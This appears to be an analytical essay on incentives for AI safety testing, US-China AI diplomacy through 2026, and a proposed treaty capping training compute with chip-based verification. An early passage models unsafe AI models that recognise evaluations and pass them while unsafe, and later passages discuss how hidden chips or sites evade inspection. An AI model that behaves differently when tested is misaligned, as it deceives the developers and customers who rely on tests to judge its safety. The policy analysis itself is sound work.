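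Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the players can recover most of the value by randomizing. In the example, the developer does the training 99.7% of the time. The customer always relies on the model after a good result, and 74% of the time after a bad one. The customer refuses just often enough that the developer gains nothing by skipping the training. Because the developer occasionally skips it, a customer who sees a bad result is exactly 80% sure that the training was done, and is indifferent between relying on the model and refusing it. The developer earns 4.99 on average. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that such an equilibrium exists when the noise is small, and argued that rational players would settle on it, although the bad outcome remains possible.

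Bagwell's argument assumes that the customer knows what the developer chose and that this choice settles whether the model is safe. AI developers have only partial control over their models, which gives the customer a reason to take the test seriously. Suppose training produces a safe model nine times in ten. Even a customer who is certain that the developer did the training should put the chance of a safe model at only 8% after a bad test result, and will therefore decline. The developer then has a good reason to do the training, because it earns about 4.6 with it and 2.0 without it. Doubt about the developer's willingness to do the training also gives the customer a reason to take the test seriously.

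Both papers also assume that the players know how often the check is wrong, and evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Suppose unsafe models recognize the test and pass it 90% of the time, while safe ones still pass 99% of the time. If customers rely on the result, a developer that does the training earns about 4.9 and one that skips it earns 5.6. The training is worthwhile in this example only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 25 percentage points. An inspector with the weights could probably achieve a gap that large when testing which model is running, since a substitute as crude as a heavily quantized copy almost never passes. When the test is of behavior, the developer's incentive depends on how many unsafe models recognize it, which customers cannot tell from the results alone.

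## A US-China agreement on advanced AI

A customer who doubts a test result can ask the developer for more evidence, perhaps even a copy of the weights, but a rival government is unlikely to get either. The United States and China are home to most frontier AI companies, but the two governments have promised each other very little about how their models will behave. The most detailed proposal for an agreement between them is mainly about computer chips.

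### What the two governments have said

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither committed to any procedure or check. Official talks on AI had already lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the last round was in May 2024 and that Trump and Xi did not agree to resume them until May 2026.

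At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out US export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel.

The two written versions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side, nearly match. The White House text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text schedules it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the official Chinese list of outcomes, *China and the United States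 reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about anything that only one side has reported.

The best-known result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November falls into that category. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report from the Chinese state news agency, reports Xi as saying that both countries should keep AI under human control at all times, not that they had agreed to do so.

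| Undertaking | Who has reported it | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments, in writing | Almost nothing before a launch |
| Hold a dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | Whether the meetings take place |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | Whether the channel opens, but not which incidents go unreported |
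| Involve humans in military decisions (November 2026) | The US side, in an interview | The military action, but not who approved it |

It is hard to say what would breach the last of these. Later in the interview Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's gun that shoots down a drone by itself would break the first version of the promise but not the second. Neither version specifies how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves 600 AI-selected targets in an hour has six seconds for each. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

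A government that controls its own officers could keep this promise even if its models were unreliable, because it only has to put a person in charge. But the evidence of a breach would be inside its own command posts. If an AI system fired without orders, the government would also have to choose between admitting that it broke the promise and accepting blame for a deliberate attack.

The incident channel is more promising, though still mostly undefined. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would have to give, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement identifies who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement at least listed the events each side had to report.

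To fill the gap, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modeled partly on the two countries' military talks about incidents at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by criminals. The two sides would exchange routine messages to keep it working, and would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by either state. That division is sensible in principle but would be hard to apply in the first hours after an intrusion, when the channel would be most useful but the victim can't yet tell a malfunction from an attack.

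### Limits on chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a far more demanding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their agreement would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council.

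The main limits are on training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
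| Research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine the checks | Banned |

The top limit is about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues set it cautiously low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, all 16 would need about four years to reach the upper limit, above which training is banned, and about two weeks to reach the lower limit, above which it requires approval. The rule on chips therefore makes a secret banned run very slow, but it would not stop a small group from secretly doing training that requires approval.

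The draft restricts chips rather than model behavior because, as Scher and colleagues argue, nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training. To keep a promise to allow no training above 10²⁴ operations, a government needs to control only the buildings that house the chips. It already has police and inspectors who can do this, and it can cut off a data center's electricity even if nobody understands the models inside.

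However, the agreement does little about models that already exist. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could break into a Chinese hospital even if everyone kept to the limits on training. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive checks. They were writing in 2025, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before allowing its newest models to help with AI research suggests that those checks may already be needed.

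The ban on research exists because better algorithms would make the other limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the number would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A developer could then use a training run that needs no approval to produce a model as capable as one from a run that is banned today. Sixteen H100s could complete such a run in two weeks. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

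### What each check can catch

The draft can rely on counting chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. It would also use several overlapping kinds of checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Smuggling out of the supply chain | Chips sold before tracking began |
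| Sales records, electricity use and inspections at short notice | Undeclared data centers | Small, scattered stocks |
| Inspectors and devices in declared data centers | Banned training on declared chips | Anything done elsewhere |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Banned research and orders to cheat | A small and loyal team |

Inspectors in a data center would first have to determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access at the start. The draft allows medium-sized training runs, but inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in them, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

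Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification in a 2025 work that Scher and colleagues cite. Three rely on the chips' own security features or on devices attached to them, and three on people. Engineers still had to build or stress-test many of the devices, so a treaty signed soon would depend heavily on human inspectors. If six independent checks each had only a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, all six would miss it less than 5% of the time. But a government that hides a whole site evades every device at once, because the devices are attached to the chips it declared.

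*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the most ambitious kind of device, a small "guarantee processor" on each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do next. Each government would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two American encryption standards. The two governments could design the processor together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each chip could have two processors, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. Both processors would still need a tamper-proof case that both sides trusted, which might mean one case inside another.

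Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors pick one in every thousand finished devices at random for thorough testing. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. With 5,000 the chance is above 99%, but with a single device it is only 0.1%. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale secret training, which takes many devices, but poorly against theft, since one compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.

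### If one side leaves openly

Inspections show each government what the other has done so far, but either could still expel the inspectors and start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen quickly if the chips still existed, whereas a country that had to rebuild the whole chip industry might need a decade or more.

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why this could make an agreement fragile even if both governments want it to last.

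| Payoff to one government | The other stays in | The other breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in | 10 | −30 |
| It breaks out | 8 | 2 |

A government that expects the other to comply will also comply, because complying is then worth 10 and breaking out is worth 8. If it thinks there is a probability x that the other side will break out, complying is worth 10 − 40x and breaking out is worth 8 − 6x. It should therefore break out if x exceeds about 6%. Perfect inspections would show only past compliance, so they would not rule out a later breakout.

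Poor control over companies or AI agents makes this worse. Imagine that inspectors find a banned training run at a Chinese company and Beijing says, truthfully, that it did not know. If the discovery raises Washington's estimate of x from 3% to 10%, the United States will break out of an agreement that both governments meant to keep. It might even consider a preventive attack, which is the danger Patell and Guest worried about.

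Aarne and Petrie also discuss agreements in which the chips enforce a shared set of rules, instead of only reporting how their owners use them. A government that wanted to break out would first have to replace its chips or defeat their protections, which would give the other side time to respond. Suppose this raises the payoff for the side left behind from −30 to 0 and lowers the payoff for breaking out alone from 8 to 4. Staying in is then the better choice unless x exceeds 75%, so the agreement could survive a lot of suspicion, including suspicion caused by an accident.

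Chips that enforce rules are also risky because a deliberate flaw in their licensing system might let one side restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways, as Aarne and Petrie warn. A government whose banks and hospitals depended on those chips would want to be very sure of the design before signing an agreement.

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on outside pressure instead. The coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to whatever means its members had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of artificial superintelligence. If it used sabotage or force, a mistake about who was responsible would be very dangerous, and it would be hard to justify punishing a government for the actions of a company it had tried to restrain.

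### Secret sites and private companies

The most obvious objection is that a country could hide chips. If it has two million chips as fast as an H100 and inspectors account for 99% of them, 20,000 are still missing. At the speed assumed earlier, those could complete a training run at the banned level in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues agree that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so they insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones.

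In the draft's favor, one training run at the banned level would not produce superintelligence. If it could, developers would have built it long ago. A run a thousand times larger would occupy the same 20,000 chips for more than three years, during which their owners would have to hide a large supply of electricity and some of the staff might reveal the project. This defense is fairly strong while progress requires enormous runs, but every improvement in algorithms weakens it.

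The research ban is harder to defend because AI agents now do some of the research it covers, and a government could run thousands of copies without hiring anyone. Scher and colleagues consider the ban checkable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview many of them. That estimate leaves out AI agents. Inspectors could monitor the chips the agents need, but the agreement allows running models, so inspectors would also have to know what the agents were working on, which brings back the problem of reading their logs.

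Private companies pose a different difficulty because a government does not fully direct them. The US government, for example, could not get Anthropic to accept a contract clause. A limit on chips would handle this difficulty better than most promises, since officials can inspect a data center and shut it down without the company's goodwill. An incident channel would be less reliable, because Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents that companies have noticed and reported.

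### Whether the agreement is worth its price

Some opponents would reject such a treaty even if the checks worked. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent has argued that a technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a halt would give up that defense without stopping the existing attackers.

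Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They reply that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments tolerate nothing close to that risk in nuclear power or other dangerous industries. They do not want the United States to stop alone. In 2025 they estimated that doing so might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

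Much of the disagreement is about that 10%. Someone who accepts it will think a halt gives up little compared with the risk it avoids. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 will think a ban on research and the loss of decades of better medicine are far too much to give up, however accurate the inspections are. Proponents also have to show that no less drastic measure would work. Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology could keep up with new weapons, or that AI could solve the safety problem during a short pause. They call the second idea an irresponsible gamble, but they don't say it is certain to fail.

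A treaty that tracks chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people might come to control an obedient superintelligence. That argument depends on whether anyone can build one. A person who thinks this unlikely would worry less about this concentration of power, though perhaps more about extinction.

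Supporters of cooperation also disagree about how fast to go. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments share information regularly, and postpones red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Scher and colleagues also describe a version that starts with transparency and proceeds in stages, but they warn that delay lets chips spread more widely and gives governments time to build secret sites. If algorithms keep improving at the rate they cite, then after five years of trust-building, inspectors would be looking for clusters less than a two-hundredth the size of those they would look for today.

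The two governments could begin by notifying each other before any training run above an agreed size, which would go further than a hotline with no defined use but stop short of a halt. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement requires similar notice for planned missile launches in the other side's direction. A government could give this notice without controlling how the model turned out, and the other could compare it with its own estimates of the data centers' electricity use.
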